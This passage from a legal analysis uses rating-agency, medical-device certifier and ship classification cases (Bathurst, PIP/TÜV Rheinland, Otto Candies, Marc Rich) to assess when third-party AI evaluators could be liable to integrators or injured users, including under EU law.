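S&P did resist the bank on the long-run spread. ABN Amro wanted to assume 1%, nearly double the historical average, and higher spreads made the notes look safer in the model. S&P's rating committee chose 0.4% for the first year and 0.8% for the other nine. But it combined those figures with 15% volatility, which it believed matched the real market. S&P's modelling also showed that the notes would lose their AAA grade if the 0.4% spread lasted two years instead of one. Jagot found no rational basis for choosing one year, except that it produced the grade.

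The rating depended on several assumptions of this kind. Each row below changes one of them and leaves S&P's other inputs alone.

| Change to S&P's assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| Volatility of 25% instead of 15% | Not AAA |
| A starting spread of 0.294%, the market figure on the day of the councils' rating, instead of 0.36% | Not AAA |
| A 0.4% spread for two years instead of one | Not AAA |
| No assumed profit from replacing the contracts every six months | Below investment grade |

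Even the 25% in the first row is lower than the volatility S&P would have found had it done the calculation.

### The version nobody tested

S&P rated several versions of the product, and the councils bought a later one. By the time S&P graded that one, on 31 October 2006, it had decided that the volatility figure should be 25% and realised that spreads had fallen too far for the standard version to earn a AAA grade. But ABN Amro described the new notes as a copy of the previous ones, and S&P gave them the same grade without running the model. The senior analyst involved called S&P's ratings of these products "analytical bs at its worst", and a colleague recommended telling the bank that S&P had "messed up".

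ABN Amro also kept a problem from S&P for fear of opening "a can of worms". Some potential investors had asked whether the rating allowed for the cost of downgrades among the companies in the indices, and it did not.

S&P therefore made two mistakes: it accepted a figure from its client that it could have checked, and it later reused the result after learning that the figure was wrong. An AI evaluator could make the first by copying a developer's claim that its filter blocks 99% of fraud prompts when the logs to test that claim are available. It could make the second by signing a result for version 4.2 of a model because the developer says it is nearly identical to version 4.1. In either case, the evaluator could not escape liability just by showing that the developer had misled it. *Bathurst* offers less guidance when the evaluator cannot check a figure because the developer refuses access.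 It is then safest to state in the signed result which figures came from the developer and that nobody has verified them.

The case does not make evaluators liable for every debatable choice of method. S&P complained that the councils wanted the court to regulate how agencies produce ratings. Varma, in *On rating Rembrandts*, quotes Jagot's answer that the case was not about alternative methods or reasonable differences of judgement. Jagot found that S&P had made errors that no reasonable agency using care and skill could have made.

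### Investors S&P had never met

On appeal, S&P admitted that the rating was flawed but denied owing the investors a duty of care. It had no contract with them, did not know who they were, and published tens of thousands of ratings that almost anyone could read. According to *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke and Edwards, 2014), S&P argued that a duty would "turn predictions about the future into guarantees".

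The appeal judges looked only at the people who would buy these notes. S&P knew that the issue was worth A$40 million and that the minimum purchase was A$500,000, so there could be at most 80 investors. It also knew that they could lose what they invested, and that its exposure would end with the notes' ten-year term, or earlier if it withdrew the rating. S&P could therefore work out the limits of its liability in amount, time and class of people. The auditors in *Ultramares* could not do this, and an evaluator that posts a result on its website usually cannot either.

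S&P also knew the rating's purpose. ABN Amro had paid for it to show to buyers, and the bank's contract with S&P allowed it to pass the rating on, according to CMS's *Financial lines*. The judges did not require direct dealings between S&P and the investors, though New York courts probably would have. S&P had understood that a single Australian investor would buy the notes, but it still owed a duty to the councils that bought them from that investor.

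The judges also reasoned that the investors could not check the rating themselves. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) explains that the rating was the only information available about the notes' creditworthiness, and that no council could "second-guess" it. S&P argued that it owed a duty of care only to vulnerable investors, and that these investors could have protected themselves. The judges answered that the investors were vulnerable because they had reasonably relied on an expert's work that they could not repeat. Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims* quotes the judges' remark that council officers "could never have asked the right questions".

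Clarke and Edwards, two commercial lawyers, doubt that an English court would be so generous to investors. They argue that an investor who cannot judge the risk of default should pay an adviser who can, or buy something else. Their objection is more persuasive against LGFS, a financial firm, than against the councils. LGFS had not realised that the notes were derivatives, which its licence did not allow it to sell, yet it also recovered its losses from S&P and ABN Amro.

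An integrator might face the same objection if a few days of ordinary testing through the developer's public interface would have revealed the fault.

### Reasonable grounds and the disclaimers

Jagot accepted that a rating is an opinion, not a guarantee. But she held that the AAA grade also conveyed that S&P believed the notes' ability to pay was "extremely strong", and that it had reached this view on reasonable grounds and with reasonable care. She found that both claims were false and that S&P knew they were.

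S&P was therefore liable because it had no proper basis for the grade, not merely because the notes failed. Integrators could use the same reasoning to challenge how an evaluator concluded that a model is "adequately safe". If the evaluator had copied an important number from the developer without checking it, the implied statement that it took reasonable care would be false, whether or not its conclusion was right.

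S&P's disclaimers failed partly because of their wording. Its letters stated that a rating was not "investment, financial or other advice". Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia* reports that the appeal judges held that this did not cover the rating, which was an expert opinion on creditworthiness and not advice to buy. A disclaimer in a report S&P issued before the sale did not withdraw the implied statement that S&P had taken care.

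In other disclaimers, S&P told investors not to base decisions on its ratings. According to De Bruyne (2016), in *Liability of credit rating agencies*, Jagot thought this contradicted the reason issuers pay for ratings, which is that investors use them. She reasoned that the ratings would be futile if the disclaimers meant S&P need not take any care. She added that an agency wanting to exclude its liability would have to display the exclusion far more prominently.

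S&P's wording was weaker than the outright refusal of responsibility in *Barclays v. Grant Thornton*, and Australian courts do enforce some disclaimers of that kind. In 2024 the High Court, Australia's highest court (Gageler, Gordon and colleagues), held that a seed producer owed no duty to farmers who had lost money because of contaminated seed. The bags carried a disclaimer, and the court found no duty partly because the producer had not accepted responsibility and the farmers could have protected themselves. Jagot also sat on the case, and Gordon had heard the *Bathurst* appeal.

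A well-drafted disclaimer might therefore protect an evaluator from a negligence claim in Australia. It would be less useful against a claim for misleading conduct, which the councils also won. Australian statutes ban misleading conduct in financial services and in trade generally, and a claimant does not have to prove a duty of care. A disclaimer helps only if it changes the impression the statement gives. *Brambles* (Taylor, Newbold and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent case in which the Federal Court found that general disclaimers did not properly qualify a company's profit forecasts. The court wanted disclaimers that were prominent and specific to the risk.

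### Who paid for the loss

The councils recovered the difference between what they had paid for the notes and what they got back. North Coast Voices' *In which Standard & Poors, ABN Amro and Local Government Financial Services* (2012) reproduces Jagot's conclusion that the financial crisis was not the real cause of the loss. A long rise in spreads could always have destroyed the notes, and the AAA grade had hidden how serious that risk was. She also refused to reduce the damages for any carelessness by the councils.

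Mondaq's *Landmark case finds financial institution reseller and ratings agency liable* puts the councils' award at A$15,864,573. Jagot held S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS each responsible for a third, about A$5.3 million. LGFS had misdescribed the notes to the councils and hidden its own conflict of interest. She also made S&P and ABN Amro each pay half of the roughly A$16 million that LGFS lost on the notes it had kept.

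LGFS was therefore a successful claimant and a losing defendant in the same case. An integrator could end up in both positions if it relies on a faulty result and then uses that result to reassure its own customers.

The appeal judges changed how the three defendants shared the councils' loss. For some kinds of claim, Australian law lets a court divide responsibility so that each defendant pays only its own share. Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment finding financial institution reseller and ratings* explains that the judges held this did not apply to claims under section 1041E of the Corporations Act, which covers false statements about financial products. On those claims, a council could collect the whole award from any one defendant, which would then have to seek contributions from the others. The High Court took the same view in another case in 2015.

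The difference between divided and joint liability matters most when a defendant is bankrupt. If an evaluator and a developer are each responsible for half of a $10 million loss and the developer has no money, the evaluator pays $5 million under divided liability but $10 million under joint liability.

### The European Union's higher threshold

The European Union gave investors a right to sue rating agencies in 2013, when it added Article 35a to its regulation on them. The right is narrower than the one the Australian councils had. De Bruyne sets out what an investor has to prove:

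- The agency broke one of the rules listed in the regulation, either intentionally or with gross negligence.
- The breach affected the rating.
- The investor reasonably relied on the rating when deciding to buy, keep or sell a financial instrument that it covered.

Ordinary carelessness is not enough for liability. The regulation leaves the meaning of "gross negligence" and "reasonably relied" to national law, so the same conduct could create liability in one member state but not another. S&P's conduct in *Bathurst* might well have met the regulation's standard, since Jagot found that no reasonable agency could have made those errors and that S&P knew of some of them before it rated the councils' notes. An agency that had forgotten to check the 15% figure would have a better defence.

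Article 35a is stricter about disclaimers. An agency cannot exclude this liability altogether, and can limit it in advance only if the limit is reasonable, proportionate and allowed by national law. Any other limit has no effect. European legislators made the claim harder to prove but prevented agencies from excluding it with a standard disclaimer. Investors can still bring ordinary negligence claims where national law permits them.

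Little case law shows how well this works. Estas (2014) found no decided cases on rating agencies' civil liability in the member states he examined, and no court appears to have awarded an investor damages under Article 35a since. In February 2018 an appeal court in Düsseldorf rejected claims by several investors over an allegedly wrong rating. ADVANT Beiten, a German law firm, reports that they lost because the agency had rated only the company that issued the investment. Investors would have the same problem under Article 35a, which requires the rating to cover the instrument they bought. An AI evaluator that had reviewed only a developer's general safety practices could make a similar argument against an integrator that lost money on one of the developer's models.

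## TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, audited and approved the quality system of a French factory that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. No German court has made it compensate the women who received the implants, but French courts have held it at fault for the same audits. The women claimed for bodily injury, so their cases did not depend on having read or trusted a certificate.

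### What TÜV Rheinland examined

The factory belonged to Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). To sell implants in the European Union, PIP had to put a CE mark on them. The mark is the manufacturer's own declaration that a product meets EU rules. For riskier medical devices, the manufacturer first needs approval from a notified body, a private certifier that a national government has accredited. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland in 1997.

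TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making implants and checking them. In 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also approved PIP's design file, which named a medical gel from an American supplier, NuSil. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) states that the company "never tested the implants" and that EU law required only certification of PIP's quality management. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never reported a breach of the regulations.

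PIP began using an unapproved gel in October 2002. The Bundesgerichtshof (2020), Germany's highest civil court, recounts that TÜV Rheinland announced its audits in advance, and that before each one PIP switched production back to the approved gel and hid the evidence. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, so the French health ministry advised women to have them removed. In France alone, more than 18,000 of the about 30,000 women with PIP implants did so. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, was sentenced to four years in prison for fraud, and the criminal courts counted TÜV Rheinland among his victims.

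The women could recover almost nothing from PIP. *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux* explains that PIP's insurance paid out at most €3 million, or about €460 per victim. TÜV Rheinland was still in business and could pay.

Similarly, an AI evaluator that reviews only a developer's safety practices can confirm that the developer has a procedure for testing every release, but not that the developer followed it for the version an integrator is using.

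### Schmitt and the duty to act on warning signs

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 for pain and suffering, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The Bundesgerichtshof asked the EU's highest court what the medical devices directive required of a notified body.

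In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not comply with the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out in *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* that the court accepted that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether a patient can sue one.

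Under the ruling, a notified body need not examine the purchase records until it sees a warning sign, but the clearest warning sign may be in those records. National courts therefore had to decide how much a certifier should notice during an ordinary audit.

Schmitt lost her case in June 2017. A lower court had found that TÜV Rheinland had not breached any duty. Germany's Bundesgerichtshof was bound by that finding, and it did not decide whether a patient could win a claim against a careless certifier.

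### The missing gel

French courts had evidence from the criminal investigation about what the auditors could have seen. PIP had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computerised records, but had not falsified the entries for the approved gel. Those entries showed that purchases fell sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. Auditors visited the factory from 24 to 26 November 2004 and checked the purchasing department. Some of them later told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

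The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. It reasoned that such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The auditors could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

TÜV Rheinland replied that the comparison was much harder than it sounds, because auditors would have had to pick out one gel from orders for many materials, work out how many implants of the relevant type PIP had made, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It argued that nobody does this unless they already suspect something, and that the implants' rupture rate had been about average until late 2009. This would be a fair answer if the auditors had missed a 10% shortfall, but it is less persuasive given that the factory had bought no gel for most of a year.

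In May 2023 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), upheld the finding of fault. Although TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary was only a subcontractor, the court also held it at fault because it had taken part in the audits and missed the same anomaly. In a separate decision that day, the court criticised the subsidiary's auditors for playing down problems they had found, and noted that they had signed the final reports.

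An AI evaluator can receive a warning of this kind without looking for it. Suppose a developer submits version 4.1 for testing but gives the evaluator usage logs showing that nearly all its customers use version 4.2. Under the French approach, the evaluator would be at fault if it signed without asking about the difference, even if the developer had set out to deceive it.

### Thirteen years of French judgments

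The French courts took a long time to reach this position. These are the main rulings, which come from several separate lawsuits:

| Date | Court | Ruling on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Aix appeal court | Not liable; overturned the Toulon ruling |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Quashed the 2015 ruling and sent the case to Paris |
| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Not liable |
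| February 2021 | Aix appeal court, in a later case | Liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Fault confirmed; compensation sent to the Lyon appeal court |

After the 2015 ruling, hundreds of women faced having to repay damages they had already received, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported. The Cour de cassation revived their case by applying *Schmitt*, as Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains.

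In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 as inadmissible. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports an award of €3,000 each, or about €40 million in total. In early 2023, the same court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 13 women an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

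The Cour de cassation then set aside the 2021 order to pay compensation because of the dates it covered. The Aix court had held TÜV Rheinland liable for every implant sold with the CE mark between April 2001 and March 2010. But it had also found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. A more careful audit in 2004 could not have protected a woman who received her implant in 2003. The Cour de cassation also quashed the Paris court's later starting date of September 2006.

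The same reasoning would limit an evaluator's liability. If the evaluator should have spotted a problem during a June review, an integrator that launched its product in March cannot blame the evaluator's June failure for the launch, but it might hold the evaluator responsible for losses that a prompt warning would have prevented.

Two more rulings followed in January and June 2024. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite them for the principle that a certifier can be liable if it should have made inspections that could have revealed the defect. TÜV Rheinland's fault is settled in France, but by early December 2026, more than 16 years after the fraud was discovered, no judgment from Lyon on the amount of compensation had come to light.

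Companies that distributed the implants also sued, and their position is closer to an integrator's than the patients' is. They bought a certified product for their business and lost money when it turned out to be dangerous. The Aix court ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate them too, and the Lyon court has to reconsider their damages along with the women's. French law makes anyone whose fault causes harm pay for it, and has no general rule against recovering pure economic loss. An integrator might therefore do better in France than in England or New York, if it could prove that the evaluator's fault caused its loss.

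### The German ruling of 2020

A German health insurer had paid for 26 women to have their PIP implants removed or replaced. It sued TÜV Rheinland for €50,287.15, relying on the women's legal claims, which had passed to it. The lower courts dismissed the case without examining the audits, because they thought a notified body could never owe patients a duty.

The Bundesgerichtshof partly disagreed. It first rejected a claim based on TÜV Rheinland's contract with PIP. German law sometimes lets an outsider sue under a contract that was meant to protect them, and courts have used this rule against experts when a client ordered a report to show to someone else. In those cases, the outsider is meant to trust the report and use it to make a financial decision. The women had never seen TÜV Rheinland's certificate, so they had not relied on it when choosing their implants. The CE mark was not a special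 seal of quality either, because no implant could legally be sold without one.

An integrator has a better argument on this point than the women did. If a developer orders a signed result to persuade customers to buy, and an integrator buys because of it, the evaluation looks much more like the expert reports in the earlier cases.

But the court held that the women could have a claim in tort. The German Civil Code gives a right to damages to anyone harmed by a breach of a law meant to protect people like them. The court decided that the rules on notified bodies are such a law because they exist to protect patients' health. It also reasoned that a notified body does the job a government licensing authority would otherwise do, and the state can be liable when such an authority is careless. Finally, the court worried about what it called asymmetric incentives. A notified body that is too strict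 risks a lawsuit from the manufacturer, so without a duty to patients it would have every reason to be lenient. Justice Kennard had made almost the same point about auditors in her *Bily* dissent.

The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg to decide whether TÜV Rheinland had broken the rules and whether that had caused the operations. In November 2023, TÜV Rheinland announced that a court had dismissed the last German claim. It counted more than 240 German decisions in its favour and said that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims. The announcement cites the 2017 *Schmitt* rulings but not the 2020 ruling.

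German and French courts now both accept that a careless notified body can owe patients damages, and they apply the same test, from *Schmitt*. They differ mainly over the facts. German courts concluded that TÜV Rheinland could not have detected the fraud, while French courts concluded that the gel purchases should have alerted it. An AI evaluator's liability could likewise depend on which documents it had and what a court thinks it should have noticed in them.

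### Why bodily injury changes the claim

Most of the obstacles that defeated lenders and investors in earlier cases do not apply to an injured patient. Indeterminate liability is less of a worry because the number of products sold limits the number of injuries. That number can be very large, but the manufacturer knows it and a certifier can ask for it.

Patients also have no realistic way to protect themselves. Barclays could have demanded a reliance letter, but a woman about to have surgery cannot commission a chemical analysis of her implant, and she has usually never heard of the notified body. A disclaimer in the certificate would do little against her claim because she has not read it or agreed to it.

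Suppose an evaluator carelessly approves a chatbot that advises people on their medicines, and a patient takes a dangerous dose on its advice. The patient may be able to sue the evaluator without having seen its report. A clinic that built the chatbot into its service and lost customers as a result would have to prove that it relied on the report, and overcome the rules against claims for pure economic loss.

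### The American rule on protective services

American courts often start from section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. It applies to someone who agrees to provide a service to another party and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third persons or their property. If that person is careless and someone suffers physical harm as a result, the injured person can sue in any of three situations:

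- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The defendant had taken over a duty that its client owed to the injured person.
- The harm happened because the client or the injured person relied on the service.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware let a man hurt by an exploding fire extinguisher pursue a claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had tested and approved the design. Section 324A does not require the victim to have known about the test, as long as one of the three conditions is met. It also covers property damage but not purely financial loss, so an integrator would have to use section 552 to recover that.

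The three conditions can still defeat a claim. Many courts hold that failing to discover an existing danger does not increase it. PIP did not rely on TÜV Rheinland to tell it what was in its own implants, and the women did not know of the certificate. In an American court, the claim might therefore depend on whether TÜV Rheinland had taken over PIP's duty to check its implants, and TÜV Rheinland would argue that it had agreed only to audit the quality system. Unlike PIP, an honest AI developer could rely on its evaluator. If it cancels its own safety tests because the evaluator is running them, an injured user can base a claim on that reliance.

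*Hanberry*, the slippery-shoe case, offers another basis for liability when the user did see the endorsement. The shopper said she had bought the shoes because of the *Good Housekeeping* seal. The magazine had told readers that it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. Its publisher, Hearst, argued that this was only an opinion. The court answered that Hearst had presented itself as an independent examiner with better knowledge than the shopper, and had lent its name to the shoes for its own profit, to encourage people to buy them. The court therefore let the shopper try to prove that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

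The court refused, however, to make Hearst liable without proof of carelessness. It reasoned that one pair of shoes might have a manufacturing fault even if the design was sound, and that an endorser who does not claim to test every item should not be liable for that pair. Similarly, PIP's implants were dangerous because they did not match the approved design. An evaluator of AI models could use this argument if the developer secretly supplied customers with a different model from the one it had submitted, but not if every copy of the model had the fault that the evaluation missed.

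### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses notified bodies again, but for relatively few systems. Developers of most high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, may assess their own compliance. A notified body is sometimes needed for biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, and for AI in products that already require one, including many medical devices. The Act does not have notified bodies assess general-purpose models, so an integrator building on such a model should not expect it to have a notified body's certificate.

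The Act's own procedure, where it applies, resembles the one TÜV Rheinland followed. The notified body examines the developer's quality management system and technical documentation, then carries out periodic audits. It must also run its own tests if the developer's tests do not satisfy it, and in some circumstances it can examine the trained model, which is more access to the product than TÜV Rheinland used. But the Act does not require unannounced visits, which the EU introduced for medical devices after the PIP scandal. Notified bodies for medical devices must now make such a visit at least once every five years and test samples from production.

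Article 31(9) of the AI Act requires notified bodies to carry "appropriate" liability insurance for their assessments, unless the state takes on the liability, but sets no minimum amount. The Act gives injured people no right to sue a notified body, so the insurance helps them only if national law provides a claim. A German court could extend the 2020 reasoning to the AI Act because the Act also aims to protect health and safety, but no court appears to have done so yet. Langenbucher opposes strict liability for AI evaluators and would instead apply to them the accreditation and independence rules for notified bodies.

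The rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and the member states' governments supported those dates in 2026.

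A separate law, the new Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Certifiers and evaluators are not among the businesses it makes liable. Only individuals can claim, for harms such as injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, so an integrator cannot use the directive to recover lost profits.

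The integrator is more likely to be a defendant. If it sells an AI product under its own name, it counts as the manufacturer and has to compensate an injured user even if nobody proves it was careless. It may be able to recover money from the developer as the maker of a defective component. It could recover money from an evaluator that approved the model only under a contract or through a claim under national tort law.

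The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people harmed by AI obtain evidence and prove causation in national courts, but would not have created a specific right to sue certifiers. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025, so national law still decides whether someone injured by an AI system can sue the body that approved it.

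## Certificates demanded by a buyer or a bank: a ship and a card processor

Unlike the patients in the PIP case, a business can refuse to buy or sign until it sees a certificate. The certifier is then more likely to know who will rely on the certificate and for what purpose. One American court made a ship inspector pay such a buyer, and another let a bank pursue a claim against a computer-security assessor.

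### What it means for a ship to be "in class"

A classification society writes technical rules for building and maintaining ships, and inspects ships against them. The shipowner hires and pays the society. If the ship complies, the society issues a class certificate and the ship is "in class". If a surveyor finds a fault that must be repaired, the society records a "recommendation". If the owner ignores the recommendation, the ship can lose its class.

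Shipowners have little choice about having their ships classed. Insuring an unclassed ship or its cargo costs too much to be practical, and no sensible business would hire such a ship. Buyers, banks and insurers read the certificates. But the classification society certifies only that the ship met its rules when the surveyor inspected it, and the owner remains legally responsible for keeping the ship seaworthy.

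### A ferry with a clean certificate

The *Speeder* was a fast aluminium ferry that carried passengers along the Japanese coast until 1998, when its owner, Diamond Ferry, took it out of service and let its class lapse. In December 1999 Otto Candies, an American shipping company, agreed to buy it on the condition that the Japanese classification society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK) first restore its class with no outstanding recommendations. NKK issued a clean certificate two weeks later, and Otto Candies paid.

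When the ferry reached Alabama, a surveyor from another society, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), found a fractured hull, missing bilge pumps, damaged engines and fuel pipes so corroded that they were a severe fire hazard. Repairs cost $328,096.43. Otto Candies sued NKK for negligent misrepresentation and won that sum after a two-day trial without a jury. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the award in *Otto Candies, L.L.C. v. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai Corporation* (2003).

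The court applied section 552 and read its "limited group" strictly. NKK had to know, when it issued the certificate, that Diamond wanted it in order to persuade Otto Candies to buy; it was not enough that NKK could have foreseen a buyer reading it. The evidence was a ship broker's letters to Otto Candies, which showed that NKK knew about the sale and the condition in the contract. NKK had never dealt with Otto Candies directly, but the court did not require that. NKK objected too late that the letters were hearsay, so the court never considered whether a timely objection could have kept them out.

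The certificate was false because the ferry violated NKK's own rules, not because it later failed ABS's inspection. NKK's expert witness said a class surveyor should have noted faults of this kind. Otto Candies' chief executive testified that the company would not have bought the ferry without the clean certificate. The court thought it reasonable to trust NKK, which was one of eleven classification societies, out of about fifty in the world, in the industry's international association.

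The amount of the award has less legal support. Repair costs come close to giving the buyer the sound ferry that the certificate described, and damages under section 552 do not normally go that far. The judges were unsure that repair costs were the right measure, but they did not change the award because NKK had not explained its objection.

An integrator could copy the buyer's precautions. Its contract with the developer could make payment conditional on a signed result for version 4.1 with no unresolved findings, and it could send that clause to the evaluator before testing begins. The evaluator would then find it hard to deny knowing that the integrator would rely on the result. The evaluator could still refuse the work, charge more or add a disclaimer, none of which was at issue in *Otto Candies*.

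The court said that claims against classification societies should be "strictly and carefully limited", because societies afraid of lawsuits might avoid the old and damaged ships that most need inspecting, owners might take less care, and fees would rise. It ruled out negligent misrepresentation claims by crew, passengers, cargo owners and charterers unless the society actually knew that the certificate was meant to guide them.

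### The owner who hired the inspector

Ten years earlier, another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, had rejected a much larger claim in *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping* (1993). Sundance had bought a car ferry and converted it in Sweden into a cruise ship for more than 700 passengers. It hired ABS to inspect the ship. In June 1984 ABS issued a class certificate, along with two safety certificates on behalf of the Bahamas, where Sundance was registering the ship.

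On 29 June the ship hit an underwater rock off British Columbia. Its hull had thirteen watertight compartments, and it should have stayed afloat with any two flooded. Only two flooded at first, but water then spread through two holes in an internal wall and through waste-water pipes that lacked valves. The ship sank at a nearby pier, but everyone survived. ABS had reported neither fault, although nobody had given it the plans for the pipes.

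ABS charged $85,000, and Sundance claimed $264 million, including punitive damages. The claim was about 3,100 times the fee, although the court put it at 700 times. The court took the gap as strong evidence that neither side had meant the fee to cover such a risk, and doubted that the industry could survive if the fee did cover it.

The court gave more weight to Sundance's control of the ship. Sundance had managed the conversion and was responsible for repairs. It also had a legal duty to provide a seaworthy ship, and it could not pass that duty on to an inspector. The judges compared Sundance to a driver who causes a crash and then sues the licensing office for declaring him fit to drive. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that trains a dangerous model and then blames its evaluator for missing the danger, though the developer could still have a claim if the contract promised particular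 tests and the evaluator never ran them.

Sundance's claims over the two safety certificates failed for a different reason. Bahamian law gave immunity to anyone carrying out government functions under its shipping statute in good faith, and the court held that this covered ABS. The immunity did not extend to the class certificate, which Sundance needed for private purposes such as insurance. ABS was therefore immune for only part of its work, although it inspected one ship for a single fee. An AI evaluator that tests a model for both a government and a developer may have to keep the two results separate, because a similar immunity might cover only the government's.

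The Second Circuit said that its ruling did not cover an outsider who had relied on a certificate. It compared Sundance to the seller in *Glanzer*, who could hardly sue the weighers because his own beans were short. (It also cited *Ultramares* as a case in which the outsider's claim succeeded, which is wrong as far as negligence is concerned.)

Spain later tried to use that opening when it sued ABS over the *Prestige*, a tanker that broke up off the Spanish coast in 2002 and spilled thousands of tons of oil. Spain told the Second Circuit that coastal countries cannot inspect every passing ship and so depend on classification societies. In 2012 the court rejected the claim because Spain had too little evidence that ABS had been reckless. It did not decide whether a classification society owes coastal countries any duty.

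### Cargo lost at sea

NKK fared better in a London case over the *Nicholas H*, a bulk carrier taking lead and zinc concentrate from South America to Europe. In February 1986 its hull cracked, and it anchored off Puerto Rico. NKK's surveyor recommended permanent repairs in a dry dock. That would have meant unloading the cargo at great expense, and the shipowner objected. On 2 March the surveyor changed his mind and approved the ship to sail after temporary welding. The welds cracked the next day, and the ship sank a week after leaving port.

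The cargo was worth more than $6 million. Maritime law capped the shipowner's liability according to the size of the ship, and the owner settled for about $500,000. The cargo owners sued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless, that his carelessness had sunk the ship, and that he should have foreseen the danger to the cargo. It still decided, by four votes to one, that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty of care.

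Lord Steyn, for the majority, held that a duty must be fair, just and reasonable even when the claimant has lost physical property. He thought a duty to cargo owners would upset a settled system. International rules limit what shipowners pay for lost cargo, cargo owners insure the rest, and premiums reflect both. If cargo owners could also sue classification societies without limit, the societies would demand indemnities from shipowners, who would then pay more than the rules require. NKK carried out about 14,500 surveys a year, so its exposure would be large. He also gave weight to NKK being a non-profit body working for safety at sea, and feared that liability would make it defensive.

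Lord Lloyd dissented. A ship repairer who carelessly leaves a cover loose is liable for cargo that the sea ruins, and he could not see why a surveyor who carelessly tells the repairer to use four bolts instead of six should not be liable too. The surveyor had no legal power to stop the ship, but in practice it would not have sailed without his approval. Lord Lloyd dismissed the predictions about insurance as guesswork because nobody had produced evidence of its cost, and he noted that hospitals are also charities and still have to take care. He would have limited the duty to emergency surveys with cargo already on board, excluding routine inspections.

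The dissenting judge's argument about evidence is strong, since the majority's account of how premiums and indemnities would change rested largely on a law journal article. But Lord Steyn was describing a real system of liability limits and insurance that both sides had traded under for decades. AI has no comparable system, and no treaty caps what a developer owes its customers. An AI evaluator could therefore use the reasoning in *Marc Rich* that liability would make inspectors defensive and that they serve a public purpose, but not the reasoning about limits and insurance, which seems to have carried the most weight.

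### Why the buyer won and the others lost

Reliance explains much of the difference. Otto Candies bought a ship because of a certificate it had read, whereas the cargo owners in *Marc Rich* did not know that NKK had surveyed the ship carrying their cargo. Two smaller American cases that the Fifth Circuit discusses fit the same pattern. In *Somarelf* (1989), ABS had supplied a certificate for a charterer's benefit, so it was liable to that charterer when the certificate misstated the ship's tonnage, which helps set the toll for the Suez Canal. In *Cargill* (1995), a cargo owner lost to the French society Bureau Veritas because it had no evidence that it had relied on the ship's certificates.

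Lord Steyn did not treat the lack of reliance as decisive, however. He was willing to assume that the surveyor and the cargo owners had a close enough relationship for a duty of care, but refused to impose one for policy reasons. The Fifth Circuit shared many of his worries about fees and timid inspectors, but used them to limit who could sue rather than to reject the claim. An English court might still side with a buyer like Otto Candies, since the facts of that case fit Lord Oliver's conditions in *Caparo* well.

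The cases also make maritime law an exception to the rule that physical harm is easier to claim for. *Classification Societies and Limitation of Liability*, a Tulane Law Review article, argues that negligent misrepresentation is the only claim outsiders can bring against a classification society under American maritime law. If so, an injured sailor who never saw the certificate could not bring the kind of claim that section 324A allows on land.

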